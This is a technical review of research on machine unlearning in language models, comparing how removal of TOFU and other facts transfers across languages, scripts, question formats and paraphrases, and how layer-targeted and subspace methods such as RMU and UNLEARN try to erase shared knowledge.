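Xiang and colleagues measured how forgetting spreads between five languages. They started with their copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each taught about TOFU's invented authors in a single language. They trained each copy to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of these authors, again in one language at a time, and repeated this with five different selections of authors.

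The table gives each copy's score, out of 100, on questions in the language it was taught. The other columns show how many points the score changed after unlearning in each language.

| Taught language | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
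| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning facts in the language they were taught in removed nearly all of them. Unlearning in English roughly halved the German and Turkish scores (margin of error ±8 points), but lowered the Russian score by only 10 points and left the Chinese score unchanged. General damage to the model can't explain the larger losses, because scores on authors Qwen was supposed to remember fell by no more than 2 points when the teaching and unlearning languages differed.

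The German and Turkish losses are surprising because these copies of Qwen had never seen the facts in English before unlearning and could hardly answer English questions about them. The copy taught in Turkish scored 11 in English, yet English unlearning lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model could already find the fact from an English question, even though it could not state the answer in English. If so, unlearning would have disturbed something the model also used to answer Turkish questions.

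Their test, with questions in English and answers in the taught language, supports this. Telling the model to answer in the taught language helped most with German and Turkish, less with Russian and least with Chinese, and the harm from unlearning in English followed the same order. Over all pairs of languages, the gain from this instruction correlated moderately (0.50) with the spread of forgetting.

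### Script, language family and training data

The five languages make it possible to compare two kinds of similarity, a shared alphabet and a shared language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian shares only the family (Indo-European), and Chinese shares neither. Xiang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of similarity help forgetting to spread, and that it spreads most between languages that share both.

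Their table gives stronger evidence for an effect of script than for an effect of language family. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score more than the German score, although German is more closely related to English. The evidence for family is largely that Russian fell 10 points and Chinese fell none, but the margins of error for those two figures meet. With only five languages, a peculiarity of Turkish or Chinese could also be mistaken for a general rule.

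Skow and colleagues found that unlearning facts through questions in one script had less effect on questions in another script, even within the same language. They had models unlearn facts through Hindi questions spelled in the Latin alphabet, while the answers stayed in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. In one example, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for the Latin-script question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Devanagari. When models unlearned through Devanagari questions instead, they answered the Latin-script questions better than the Devanagari ones. The pattern held for two unlearning methods and two model families.

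One likely reason is that unlearning depends partly on the tokens of a name. "Keto Varamidze" is spelled the same in English, German and Turkish questions, so a model that has learned to refuse English questions about her may also refuse German ones. The Russian spelling, "Кето Варамидзе", shares no tokens with it. Researchers could test this by keeping the name in Latin letters in otherwise Russian questions.

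Xiang and colleagues also propose that forgetting spreads further from languages with more pretraining text. The English results fit this well. German scores fell 41 points after unlearning in English, while English scores fell 17 after unlearning in German, and the difference between English and Turkish was even greater. Xiang and colleagues also class Chinese as a language with a large share of Qwen's training text, but unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other four taught languages by an average of only 8 points, compared with 14 for German. The advantage may be specific to English, perhaps because many models' middle layers are biased towards English.

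### Facts taught in five languages

Most real facts that matter to a developer appear in several languages, so a model can learn them in each. Xiang and colleagues tested this case by teaching models about the authors in all five languages, then unlearning two of those authors in one language. They also ran a smaller version of the whole experiment once, on Gemma2-9B. The table shows what share of its score each model lost in four languages after unlearning in English.

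| Language of question and answer | Qwen, taught only in that language | Qwen, taught in all five | Gemma, taught only in that language | Gemma, taught in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0% | 8% | 46% | 12% |
| German | 46% | 47% | 83% | 72% |
| Russian | 11% | 20% | 67% | 40% |
| Turkish | 56% | 53% | 91% | 93% |

The comparison also tests whether models store a separate copy of each fact for each language. If a model taught in all five languages did, unlearning in English should harm its Chinese answers less than those of a model taught only in Chinese, which would have no English copy for the unlearning to change instead.

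Gemma's results fit this prediction. Unlearning the facts in English removed 46% of its Chinese score when it had learned them only in Chinese, but 12% when it had learned them in all five languages. Its loss in Russian also shrank. Qwen's results do not fit, since its losses were about the same or slightly larger after it learned the facts in all five languages. Gemma's figures come from a single run. Teaching in five languages also gave it about five times as many examples of each fact, which could have made the facts harder to remove even if it did not store separate copies.

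Script can matter less with some unlearning methods. Xiang and colleagues repeated the single-language experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, apparently on Gemma, since the starting scores are the same. After gradient ascent in English, the model lost 80% to 89% of its score in every taught language, including Chinese. With NPO it lost 57% to 66%. They describe the patterns as broadly consistent with their main results, but the model no longer kept much more of its score in Chinese and Russian than in German and Turkish. They do not report retain-set scores for these two methods, so some of the loss may be general damage to the model.

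### Ten languages and a retain-only model

Farashah and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on TOFU in ten languages at once, then unlearned two authors in each language separately. Unlike Xiang and colleagues, they also trained a retain-only model. They published the average probability of the correct answers for every combination of languages, so the residual access, $R$, can be calculated from their figures. The table gives $R$ after unlearning in English.

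| Language of question and answer | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with a penalty for drift | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Indonesian | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Korean | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Persian | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
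| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The penalty in the middle column discourages the model from changing its predictions on text it should retain.

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning is mostly confined to the language where it is done. That fits NPO, which left an average of 84% of access intact in the other nine languages. But it understates the effect of gradient difference, which left 49% on average and only 16% in French.

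The columns are not directly comparable, because the methods removed different amounts of knowledge in English. Gradient difference lowered the probability of the correct English answers to zero, below the retain-only model's 0.09. It also lowered the probability of answers that Aya should have kept, from 0.98 to 0.74 in English and from 0.97 to 0.87 in French. Some of the apparent forgetting in French is therefore general damage to the model. NPO barely harmed the retained answers, but it did not fully remove the facts in English either.

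For example, one of the invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, won the Prix Goncourt. After English unlearning with gradient difference, Aya said he had won a nonexistent "Pearl of the Persia" award when asked in English, but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After French unlearning with the same method, it answered wrongly in both languages, and its French answer was a repeated fragment of his name.

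The order of the languages in the table hardly changes between methods, and it doesn't consistently follow script or language family. French and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, lost the most with gradient difference. But Korean, which shares neither script nor family with English, lost nearly as much. Hindi and Persian, which belong to the same family as English, lost the least.

Farashah and colleagues compared the spread of forgetting with three measures of distance between languages. Similarity of sentence structure predicted the spread best, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, so it accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The two measures based on sounds did worse.

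The amount of text available in a language did not reliably predict how well unlearning carried over to other languages either. Arabic is in the highest resource class the paper uses, and Indonesian is two classes lower. But with gradient difference, unlearning in Indonesian left the correct answers in the other languages with an average probability of 0.54, close to the 0.51 left by unlearning in English, while unlearning in Arabic left 0.68.

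Which direction transfers more can also depend on the method. Farashah and colleagues report that unlearning in Russian affected English more than unlearning in English affected Russian. With the drift penalty, the remaining probability was 0.19 in English after Russian unlearning and 0.35 in Russian after English unlearning. But with ordinary gradient difference both were 0.45, and with NPO the English probability was slightly higher than the Russian one. A developer can't conclude from one method that Russian is generally a better language than English for unlearning.

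### Stereotypes spread differently

In a second experiment, Farashah and colleagues tried to remove national stereotypes that Aya had learned in its original training. They turned an existing collection of stereotypes into multiple-choice questions in the same ten languages. One question describes a wealthy person and asks who the person is. The options are a nationality that the stereotype links with wealth, three other places of origin, and "Unknown". Unlearning penalized the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown".

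Unlearning in English greatly reduced the share of stereotyped answers in all the languages tested. NPO gave similar results. Farashah and colleagues attribute the spread to representations that the languages share.

A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the model for answering "Unknown", so it may have learned a general habit of choosing that answer. Farashah and colleagues had to add a penalty based on unrelated questions because without one the model gave neutral answers to those too. Such a habit could transfer easily between languages while the stereotype stayed in the weights. For TOFU, by contrast, gradient difference and NPO only made the correct answer less likely and didn't train the model to give a particular answer instead.

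Neutral answers in Japanese rose substantially after unlearning in nearly every language. But the model also got significantly worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, so some of the fall in stereotyped answers may reflect damage to its Japanese.

### What remained in 174 combinations of language and script

Skow and colleagues unlearned the facts from the models they had taught in a single language, using that same language. They then looked for what remained in the other languages, where all the models' knowledge of the facts had come by transfer.

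The table shows the average share of access that each method removed, where 100% matches the retain-only model. In the last two columns, both the question and the answer are in another language.

| Method | Removed: question in another language, answer in the taught one | Removed: both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
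| SimNPO | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Forgetting spread much further across languages here than in most of the experiments with Qwen and Aya, but it was uneven. SimNPO removed more than four fifths of the access to the facts on average, but about half remained in the worst language. Gradient difference looks best partly because it often went too far, making the correct answer less likely than in the retain-only model.

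SimNPO and RMU each removed about 91% of the models' access to the facts when the question was in another language and the answer was in the language the facts were taught in. They removed less when the answer was also in the other language. But the models had gained little access through these routes in the first place, so questions in a language that kept three quarters of its access might still rarely get a correct answer.

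For each unlearned model, Skow and colleagues identified the language that kept the largest share of its access, leaving out languages in which the model had learned too little to measure. With RMU, this was most often Russian (27 of 70 models), followed by English (10) and Arabic (6). The results for SimNPO were more scattered. Kannada was the most common, with five models, followed by North Levantine Arabic and Kamba (a language of Kenya) with four each, and Russian, Simplified Chinese, Galician and Gujarati with three each.

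With gradient difference, Russian, Simplified Chinese and North Levantine Arabic each kept the most access to the removed facts in four models, and Wolof did in three. In 12 of the 70 models, no language kept more access than the retain-only model had.

Most of the languages that Skow and colleagues list as stubborn have little training text, but so do 101 of the 174 they tested. The repeated appearance of Russian and Chinese is more informative, because it shows developers that leaks are not confined to obscure languages. These two may be stubborn because models can express facts well in them and they are somewhat distant from the language of unlearning, since neither uses the Latin alphabet. This is a guess, and it does not explain English, which was stubborn mainly in Llama models.

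### Why the studies disagree

The way the models learned the facts explains much of the disagreement. Skow and colleagues also taught models the same kind of facts in six languages and unlearned them in one. They used SimNPO with the same stopping rule, so the results are fairly easy to compare with those for models taught in a single language:

| Facts taught in | Facts unlearned in | Average access left in the other languages |
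|---|---|---|
| One language | The same language | 18% |
| Six languages | One of the six | 72% to 88%, depending on the model and the set of languages |

A model that learned a fact only in English relies on its English knowledge to answer in Russian, and unlearning in English removes much of that knowledge. A model that also learned the fact in Russian relies on it less. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the written replies from the models taught in six languages still contained the full correct answer, measured across those languages.

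This does not prove that such a model stores a second copy of the fact. Training on Russian text might instead strengthen the steps that turn a shared copy into a Russian answer, and English unlearning might leave those steps intact. Either way, a retained Russian document poses a greater risk than transfer from English would suggest. If Varamidze's birthplace appeared in both languages, the developer should expect much of the Russian knowledge to survive English unlearning.

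How far forgetting spreads between languages also depends on the method. Methods that push directly against the correct answer, such as gradient ascent and gradient difference, spread it furthest in all three of the larger studies. Skow and colleagues' comparison is the most convincing because they matched the amount of forgetting in the taught language. RMU, which instead disturbs activity within the model, left the most knowledge behind. But wider forgetting can also affect facts the model should keep. Gradient difference lowered Aya's scores on those facts much more than NPO did.

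The two studies also used different rules for when to stop unlearning. Farashah and colleagues ran every method for five passes through the data, regardless of the result. NPO still had an $R$ of 0.18 in English at that point, whereas Skow and colleagues' rule would have required about 0.05 or less. With more training, NPO would probably have removed more in the other languages too, so Farashah and colleagues' comparison can't show how far its forgetting spreads once it meets that stricter standard in English.

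A model's starting score in each language also affects how far unlearning lowers it. English unlearning lowered Qwen's Turkish score by 55 points when Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, but by only 4 when it had learned them in English. In the second case Qwen had scored just 10 in Turkish before unlearning, so it lost 40% of its score, and the small drop doesn't show that unlearning failed to spread. Skow and colleagues also found that the languages that gained most from teaching lost most in unlearning, partly because a model can't lose knowledge it never had. Residual access corrects for the starting level, unless that level is very low.

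The results are also hard to compare because Xiang and colleagues judged the meaning of written answers, while the other two studies used answer probabilities for their main results. An $R$ of 0.5 in Aya might therefore correspond to a much smaller loss on Xiang and colleagues' scale.

All three studies taught invented facts in a short round of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues warn that knowledge from pretraining may respond differently to unlearning. The stereotypes in Aya did come from its original training, and English unlearning affected them in every language tested. However, that experiment may have taught the model to answer "Unknown" without removing what it had learned. None of these experiments tested whether English-only unlearning of real facts from pretraining also removes them in other languages.

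## Does unlearning a fact in one format remove it in others?

Even within one language, unlearning can remove a fact in one format but leave it in another. Afterward, a model may answer "I don't know" when asked where a novelist was born but still pick the right city from a list. Researchers have found such gaps between ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple choice, and between two wordings of the same question. Nobody appears to have looked for them with triples, tables or code.

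### Famous people in three kinds of test

Ye and colleagues used facts about 200 well-known people, such as Stephen King's birth year. They had models unlearn the facts in one format, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell in others. Training the model to refuse cut this probability by 58% on ordinary questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent cut it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple choice.

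Ye and colleagues describe two patterns of failure, which depend on the form of the training examples. If the examples are questions and answers, unlearning mainly changes how the model responds to questions. For example, it learns to reply that it has no information about Stephen King, but it may still retain facts about him, which it can use in tasks that don't resemble the training questions.

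Unlearning on running text, such as a short biography, makes particular words less likely to follow the words before them. This also affects fill-in-the-blank sentences, where the model has to produce the same words, but it affects multiple-choice questions less, because the model may only have to produce a letter.

One benchmark tests unlearning methods on different expressions of the same knowledge. Its results showed that the effectiveness of existing methods depended on how the knowledge was expressed, and that this problem was widespread and severe.

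Multiple choice is an easier test in one respect, because the model only has to recognize the answer among the options. Guessing also limits how far the score can fall. With four options, a model that went from 90% to chance (25%) would show a relative drop of 72%, not 100%. A drop of 5% is still tiny by comparison.

The way a multiple-choice test is scored can also affect whether a fact appears to have been removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares choosing the most probable letter from A to D with choosing the option whose text the model gives the highest probability. After further fine-tuning meant to bring back unlearned knowledge, accuracy returned to its original level with the first method but not the second. A developer who used only one method could therefore misjudge what the model still knows.

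### Invented authors in five new formats

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, used TOFU's invented authors instead of famous people, so the models had met the facts only as questions and answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU and unlearned some of the authors with three methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference. They then tested the same information in five other formats:

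| Format | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the answer from two, three or four options |
| Fill in the blank | Complete a passage with the last words missing |
| Analogy | Supply one author's birthplace after seeing another author's name and birthplace |
| Odd one out | Find the one fact that comes from the forget set among facts from the retain set, or the reverse |
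| Comprehension | Answer a question after reading a passage that contains the answer |

Unlearning seemed to work fairly well when Llama-2 was tested with ordinary questions. Its score on the forgotten authors fell far below its score before unlearning, though it stayed above that of the original model, which had never learned about them. On fill-in-the-blank passages, its score stayed much further above the original model's and closer to its own score before unlearning. Results also varied by format for the other methods and for Phi-1.5.

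The size of the gap is hard to judge because Joshi and colleagues scored each format differently. They scored ordinary questions by word overlap, multiple choice by the share of correct answers, and blanks by the probability of the missing words. A drop on one scale doesn't correspond to the same drop on another. Residual access, calculated separately for each format, would be easier to compare.

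No format was the most revealing in every case. In some cases the unlearned model chose the correct option but could not produce the answer in another format. In another, its free-form answer was almost correct, but its answers in two other formats were wrong. A developer therefore can't test only the format that usually leaks most.

The comprehension test includes the answer in a passage, so a model that has merely lost a fact should still be able to answer correctly. Llama-2 did worse on this test after unlearning, even on passages about authors it was supposed to remember. Some of the low scores in other formats may therefore reflect damage to the model's ability to answer questions rather than lost facts.

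### Unlearning sentences and unlearning questions

Most of these experiments vary the test, but Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, also varied the form in which the model unlearned a fact. They took facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they selected 200 facts that the model had learned in pretraining.

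They turned every triple into a sentence for one set of unlearning runs, and into a question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" for another. They tested both sets with questions of the second kind. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly the unlearned model's answer and confidence supported the fact. If $f$ is this rating, the effectiveness of unlearning is the average over all the facts of:

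$$\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means that no support for the fact remained, and 0 means that nothing changed. The table shows four of the 20 combinations of model and method. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which uses fewer computing resources. "Neighbours kept" is the share of questions about nearby facts in the database that the model answered the same way as before.

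| Model and method | Sentences: effectiveness | Sentences: neighbours kept | Questions: effectiveness | Questions: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.16 | 95% | 0.80 | 26% |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA | 0.18 | 99% | 0.69 | 94% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | −0.02 | 96% | 0.89 | 73% |
| Qwen, NPO with LoRA | 0.39 | 94% | 0.06 | 93% |

Unlearning with questions was more effective than unlearning with sentences in 14 of the 20 combinations. For Llama, the average effectiveness was 0.45 with questions and 0.10 with sentences. For Qwen, the averages were 0.49 and 0.31, although each form did better in half of Qwen's combinations.

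Much of the advantage of unlearning with questions probably comes from testing the model with questions too. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the models could still complete the sentences, so a low score after unlearning with sentences could mean that the forgetting didn't carry over to questions, or that the model hadn't forgotten much. The models kept most neighbouring facts in these runs, which suggests that longer or stronger training might have removed more.

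Wei and colleagues conclude that unlearning with sentences preserves more of the model's other knowledge. They suggest that sentences change the weights more gently, whereas questions target a specific output, such as "Yes". The results for Llama after gradient ascent support their explanation about questions. The model changed its answers to 74% of the neighbouring questions, yet its MMLU score stayed at 63.3%. Unlearning had apparently trained it to stop answering "Yes" to this type of question, rather than removing most of its knowledge of the surrounding facts.

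Yao, Xu and Liu had already warned of this kind of shortcut in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023). If the forget set consists of questions and the data for preserving normal behaviour is book text, a model can learn to react to the format alone. It then answers questions badly in general but still writes normal prose. They recommend using the same format for both sets. This protects the model's answers to other questions, but it doesn't make the model forget the fact in other formats.

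A fact may also remain available through related facts. One unlearning run greatly lowered a model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, so the rating model could infer the fact. When Wei and colleagues let the rating model use such links, the measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most combinations. Changing the format of the forget set wouldn't prevent this, because the set doesn't contain the related facts.

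### Changes of spelling and wording

A fact can also survive unlearning when only the script changes. In the Hindi test by Skow and colleagues, unlearning through questions in either the Latin alphabet or Devanagari had much less effect on the same questions in the other script.

The test covered 318 facts about 20 authors in 16 runs. SimNPO lowered the answer's probability by an extra factor of about 420 when the test used the same script as the unlearning rather than the other script. For RMU, the extra factor was about 3,900.

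Skow and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unlearning suppresses syntactic routes to a fact rather than its meaning. The Hindi result supports a narrower conclusion, because the two versions of each question have the same words and grammar and differ only in script, and therefore in tokens. Testing the role of syntax requires rewording the questions within one script.

Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword TOFU's English questions, using a classification of 25 types of paraphrase. Not every type suits every question, and they ranked only nine of the types. For each pair of types, they took the questions that had been reworded in both ways and checked which version led the model to give the correct answer a higher probability. The table shows how often each type produced the higher probability in these comparisons, before and after unlearning with SimNPO, averaged over three model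 families. The examples are invented.

| Change to "Where was Keto Varamidze born?" | Example | Won before unlearning | Won after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Could you tell me where Keto Varamidze was born? | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordinate clause | What is the name of the city where Keto Varamidze was born? | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Type of sentence | Tell me where Keto Varamidze was born. | 53.7% | 58.1% |
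| Common synonym | What is Keto Varamidze's place of birth? | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Word order | Keto Varamidze was born where? | 37.6% | 41.7% |

After unlearning, the answer remained most accessible through questions with a different modal verb in all three model families. But the lead of these questions was even larger before unlearning, so they seem to be easier for the models in general rather than specifically missed by unlearning. The ranking is also based on only 28 such questions.

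The changes between the two columns are better evidence of how forgetting spreads. Wordings that altered the sentence structure, including its voice or clause order, did better against the others after unlearning than before, while wordings that only replaced words with synonyms did worse. Forgetting may therefore carry over more easily to a synonym than to a new sentence structure. This reading is tentative because the samples are small and a win can reflect a tiny difference in probability.

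The difference can be large for a single question. After unlearning, a model gave the correct name of an author born in Baku a probability of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name".

Sentence structure also seems to affect whether forgotten facts return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines what happens when a model that has unlearned TOFU facts trains on other, harmless text. The facts came back more consistently when that text had the same sentence structure as the forgotten examples than when it shared only their topic. This training changed the weights in nearly the same direction as retraining on the forgotten facts. A developer who removes Varamidze's birthplace and later fine-tunes the model on "Where was ... born?" questions about other people might therefore partly restore the fact.

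### Redirecting the person instead of the fact

Adding more forms to the forget set can never cover every form, so Ye and colleagues looked for something that all forms share. A question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice item about Stephen King all mention him, so the model has to activate its internal concept of him each time. Their method, rank-one concept redirection, changes the weights so that his name activates a different, harmless concept.

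Like ROME, the method treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The key for the person, $k$, retrieves the output $Wk$. To make the same key retrieve a different output, $v_{\text{new}}$, it is enough to make a change of this general form:

$$W' = W + (v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u^{\top}k = 1$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_{\text{new}}$. For any other input $x$, the output shifts by $(v_{\text{new}} - Wk)$ times the number $u^{\top}x$. A good choice of $u$ keeps this number close to zero for inputs that represent other people, so the model still recognizes them. The change is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

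The edit takes seconds and requires no further training. In Ye and colleagues' tests, it removed knowledge across different forms much better than the usual methods did, and the edited models still wrote natural answers. But a model that treats one person as another may state the second person's details as if they belonged to the first, and a user is less likely to notice this than a refusal or gibberish.

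The method suits requests to forget everything about a person but is poorly suited to removing one fact. If Varamidze wanted a model to forget her birthplace but still recommend her novels, redirecting her name to another novelist would also remove her books, her prizes and her year of birth. Ordinary unlearning can target a single question, with her other facts in the retain set, though it may miss some forms of that question.

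Redirection may also leave the fact retrievable through some questions. "Which novelist was born in Kutaisi?" doesn't contain Varamidze's name, so the model may answer without using the altered entry. The edit could also fail to affect the Russian spelling of her name, just as the English edits of Verma and colleagues largely failed to carry over to Hindi and Urdu. Both points are inferences from how the edit works. A developer could test them by adding reversed questions and other scripts to the benchmark.

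### From prose to triples, tables and code

No published experiment appears to have made a model unlearn facts in prose and then tested whether the model could still supply them as triples, table rows or code. There also seem to be no experiments in which a model unlearned a database entry or a Python dictionary and was then asked about its contents in prose.

The analogy test by Joshi and colleagues comes closest to the first experiment. It lists names and attributes with almost no sentence around them, much like a database record, but it also shows the model a worked example, which a record wouldn't include. The researchers built the test from triples that GPT-3.5 had extracted from TOFU. The nearest evidence for the second experiment comes from Wei and colleagues, who started with database triples but rewrote every one as a sentence or question before unlearning.

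These studies make it likely that some knowledge would survive in structured formats. A model trained to refuse questions would probably still complete `"birthplace": "` in a Python dictionary, because that isn't a question. Gradient ascent might work better, since the missing word is still "Kutaisi", but the text before it is very different from an English sentence. The effect of RMU would depend on whether a dictionary entry produces internal activity similar to that of the unlearned prose.

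How the model learned the fact would probably matter as much as the unlearning method. The model learns about TOFU's fictional writers in a single format, so its ability to recall facts about them in another format depends on transfer. A real novelist may appear in articles, database dumps and code. Skow and colleagues taught models facts in six languages, and after unlearning in one, the models kept most of their access in the other five. If formats behave like languages, a model that learned Varamidze's birthplace from both an article and a JSON file could keep most of its ability to complete the JSON after unlearning the article.

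Joshi and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question. A model would learn the same facts in several formats, unlearn them in only some, and then be tested in every format. To cover the missing cases, one group of facts would have to appear only in prose, another only in structured data and a third in both. A retain-only model trained on the same mixture of formats would show how many correct answers come from guessing.

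## Does removing the shared part of a fact remove it everywhere?

Ordinary unlearning often leaves a fact available in another language or format. Changing the part of the model that every language uses might prevent this. Two research teams have used this approach to make models fail to produce facts in several languages at once. Neither team proved that the facts were gone from the weights or tested triples, tables or code.

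### Where ordinary unlearning acts

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer "I don't know" to questions about a few of TOFU's invented authors. Before and after this unlearning, they gave the model a question in English and in translation, then compared, at each layer, the hidden states at the end of the two prompts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

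Unlearning hardly changed how similar the two versions of a question were in the early and middle layers. The differences appeared in the later layers, where the model prepares an answer in a particular language. Comparing the same question before and after unlearning also showed most of the change in the later layers. Languages seem to share the middle stage of recall, so this suggests that the model still retrieved the fact but then failed to state it.

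However, Xiang and colleagues caution that similar hidden states don't prove the model is retrieving the same fact. Even unrelated questions had highly similar hidden states, so only the differences between layers and models are informative. The training goal may also explain part of the result, because a model could learn to say "I don't know" by changing only its last steps.

A second analysis compared the unlearned model with the original Qwen, which had not been trained on the invented authors. The unlearned model's hidden states did not return to those of the original, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed or reorganized. The original Qwen is the wrong standard, however, because the unlearned model still contained information about 198 other invented authors and how TOFU's answers are phrased, so it should differ from the original even after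 perfect unlearning. A model trained only on the retained data would have been a fairer comparison.

The best evidence for suppression is that Xiang and colleagues could restore much of the lost recall without retraining the model. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, also argue more generally that a model that refuses questions about a particular person must still contain some information about that person. That information need not include the person's birthplace, though.

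### Changing a single middle layer

If changing late layers mainly suppresses answers, changing earlier layers might do more than suppress them. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) tested this in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* by restricting unlearning to one layer at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school and university exam questions in seven languages. They then used RMU, which disturbs a model's internal activity, to make it forget high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. The unlearning examples were in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but not German, French, Hindi or Italian.

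| Layer changed (of 32) | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, three unlearning languages | History and law, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 69% | 52% |

Changing layer 30 had almost no effect, presumably because the model had already computed the answer by then. Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but ruined performance in languages not used for unlearning. In German, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. Neither problem occurred at layers 9 and 16. Using German, French and Italian for unlearning instead gave similar results.

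This was a hard test of transfer because the model had learned the chemistry questions directly in every language. In experiments by Skow and colleagues, facts taught in several languages were much harder to remove by unlearning in only one.

Li and colleagues chose the layers with two measurements. Alignment is high if sentences that are close together in the model's internal activity in English are also close together in Hindi. Specificity is high if sentences cluster by language instead of meaning. A layer $l$ qualifies if it meets both conditions:

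$$\text{alignment}_l \geq \text{average alignment}, \qquad \text{specificity}_l \leq \alpha \times \text{lowest specificity}$$

The constant $\alpha$ ranged from 1.5 to 4.5, depending on the model. For Llama it was 2.5, which selected layers 8 to 23. For RMU, the researchers then chose layer 9, the earliest layer where alignment peaked, so that the disturbance would carry through all the later layers. Since half the model's layers qualified and layer 16 did slightly better than layer 9, the measurements identify a broad middle region more than a single best layer.

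The effect also depends on the unlearning method and the model. SimNPO removed all the chemistry answers at layer 9 and kept 59% accuracy on history and law. It still kept 55% when it changed one of the first few layers, so intervening early does not always cause the severe damage seen at layer 2. SLUG, which makes a single large change, left 35% accuracy on chemistry at layer 20 and reduced accuracy on history and law to 31%.

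After RMU changed the selected layer, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 16% of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 34% after RMU changed a late layer. BLOOM no longer answered any chemistry questions correctly, but its accuracy on history and law was so low throughout that the test gave little evidence of whether unlearning preserved other knowledge. The most consistent finding across methods and models is that changing a late layer removes little knowledge.

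The near-zero chemistry scores do not necessarily mean that unlearning removed Llama's knowledge of chemistry. Before any fine-tuning, Llama scored 12% in English and 3% to 7% in the other languages. Unlearning pushed its scores below those levels, so it may have stopped giving usable answers to chemistry questions. The forget set was also an entire school subject, and the retain set came from distant subjects. Removing one novelist's birthplace while keeping her books and prizes would require much greater precision.

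Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to read the model's answers from its intermediate layers. The probability of the correct English chemistry answers there fell from 29% to 1.5%, while the probabilities for history and law changed little. They conclude that the knowledge was genuinely removed. But RMU works by pushing the model's internal activity towards random values, so the logit lens would probably fail to find the answer even if other layers still stored it. Their result shows that the disruption starts well before the output, but it doesn't show that the fact is absent from the weights.

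### Subtracting what the languages have in common

A layer contains many facts, so Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, try to remove only the directions in the weights that a piece of knowledge uses. A set of these directions is called a subspace. Their method, UNLEARN, has three steps.

It begins with a network of the same design but random weights. The researchers train this network on the forget set one layer at a time, keeping every other layer frozen. They let each trained matrix, $T$, vary in only a few directions (16 in their first experiments). These directions form the subspace for the forget set.

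The second step protects related knowledge. The researchers train another set of matrices on something the model should keep, then remove the overlap from the first set. For a direction $v$ from the forget set and a direction $u$ from the knowledge to keep, the calculation is:

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

The new direction, $v'$, is at right angles to $u$. Applying this to all the directions in $T$ gives a cleaned matrix, $T'$. Finally, the researchers subtract a mixture of the two matrices from the model's weights, $W$:

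$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher value gives more protection to related knowledge.

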